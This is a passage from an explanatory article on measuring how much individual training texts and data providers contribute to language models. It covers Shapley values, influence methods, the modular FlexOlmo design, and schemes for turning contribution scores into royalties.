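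About 16% of the texts in a 10-billion-token sample had negative values. Retraining without these texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, which is good evidence that the values can identify unhelpful data. The result doesn't show that the values divide credit accurately among the remaining providers. Anyone designing a payment scheme would also have to decide whether the owner of a harmful text gets nothing or owes money.

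In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new texts based on a training page, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their influence on each new text. Even when a new text shared only the page's general topic, the original page ranked around 142nd on average, compared with about 20,917th under BM25 keyword matching. They conclude that some authors deserve royalties on generated text even when it does not closely resemble their work. But a high rank does not show how large those royalties should be. Other pages could also have taught the model the same things, and the researchers did not retrain the model without the original page.

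The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step using its past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training gradient in the formula with Adam's update. In one run, the new scores correlated above 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the older formula. GPT-2 small trained at 95% of its normal speed with this method.

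Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining with each optimiser and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. But noise could explain much of the disagreement, because retraining can rarely detect the effect of one example. Comparing two Adam runs with different seeds would help separate these explanations.

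These methods require the validation text before training begins. LoGra, the compressed-gradient influence method mentioned earlier, can score answers that a finished model gives later. It shortens the two vectors in each term $g_t a_t^\top$ of a linear layer's gradient before multiplying them:

$$\sum_t (P g_t)(Q a_t)^\top$$

The matrices $P$ and $Q$ project the vectors into fewer dimensions, so the software never has to build the full gradient. A developer can store the results once and add up the scores by provider for each new answer. But LoGra estimates the effect of removing data and does not divide a fixed total. Providers with duplicate data could therefore get almost no credit, as A and B did under leave-one-out. LoGra also performed too poorly in Sun and colleagues' retraining tests to justify precise payments.

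### Keeping each provider's data in a separate module

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) makes a dataset simple to remove by storing what the model learns from it in separate parameters. Each data owner receives a copy of a public model and trains a new module on its own data while the public parameters stay fixed. A router selects which modules process each token. Every module has its own entry in the router, so a developer can remove the module and its entry without retraining. Unlike participants in federated learning, the owners can train at different times and never exchange updates.

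The test model combined a 7-billion-parameter public model with seven modules, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The researchers used available data to imitate private collections. The combined model averaged 52.4 on a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Shi and colleagues describe the gain as 41%, but these averages imply 24%. Removing the news module lowered the quality of generated news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

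Shi and colleagues' design would make exact Shapley values practical, although they do not propose a payment formula. Seven modules can be combined in 128 ways, and a developer could test every combination without training another model. Testing the specialist models alone would be misleading, because each of the seven had a lower average score than the public model.

Such values would measure the contribution of a module, not exactly that of its data. A module also adds parameters and training, so a fair test would replace it with one trained on more public text instead of simply removing it. Removing a module also leaves any copies of its training text in the public model or in other modules.

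Owners also have to trust that others can't recover their data from the module. Researchers tested this on 10,000 mathematics documents and extracted 0.7% of them from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend training with differential privacy when the data is sensitive.

### From scores to payments

If a $900,000 fund were divided in proportion to the Shapley values in the first example, A and B would each receive $250,000 and C would receive $400,000. This treats the providers as responsible for the entire benefit. If we add the developer as a fourth participant and assume the data is worth nothing without them, the developer's Shapley value is about 19.2 of the 30 points, which leaves 10.8 for the providers. The axioms do not determine whether the developer should count as a participant.

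They also don't determine what to measure. A model that scores twice as high on a benchmark may not earn twice as much revenue. Averaging over all orders is also debatable when a developer already has a large web corpus and is considering one more licence, because what the new data would add to that corpus is more relevant to the decision. But paying providers only for what their data adds would give A and B nothing, even though the developer needs data from one of them.

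One response is for creators to form coalitions and bargain collectively, a proposal by Vincent and colleagues that Wührl and colleagues cite. Whether a coalition raises its members' combined payment depends on the payment rule. Under leave-one-out, A and B get nothing separately but would get 10 points as a coalition, whereas under the Shapley value, forming a coalition would lower their combined payment from 16.67 points to 15.

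Money paid to a data provider may also not reach the author. Wührl and colleagues note that publishers sometimes license work without its creators' consent. A contribution score for a publisher's archive doesn't determine how the publisher should divide the money among its writers. Outsiders also can't calculate a score if the developer doesn't disclose what data it used.

Users of language models may want to check whether a source is trustworthy or avoid plagiarising it, and an annual payment to a publisher helps with neither. Wührl and colleagues therefore propose that creators, users and companies negotiate separate attribution rules for each use, then test whether those rules achieve their goals. A fact-checking tool might have to link to a source that supports each claim, while a licensing fund might divide its money according to measured contribution.
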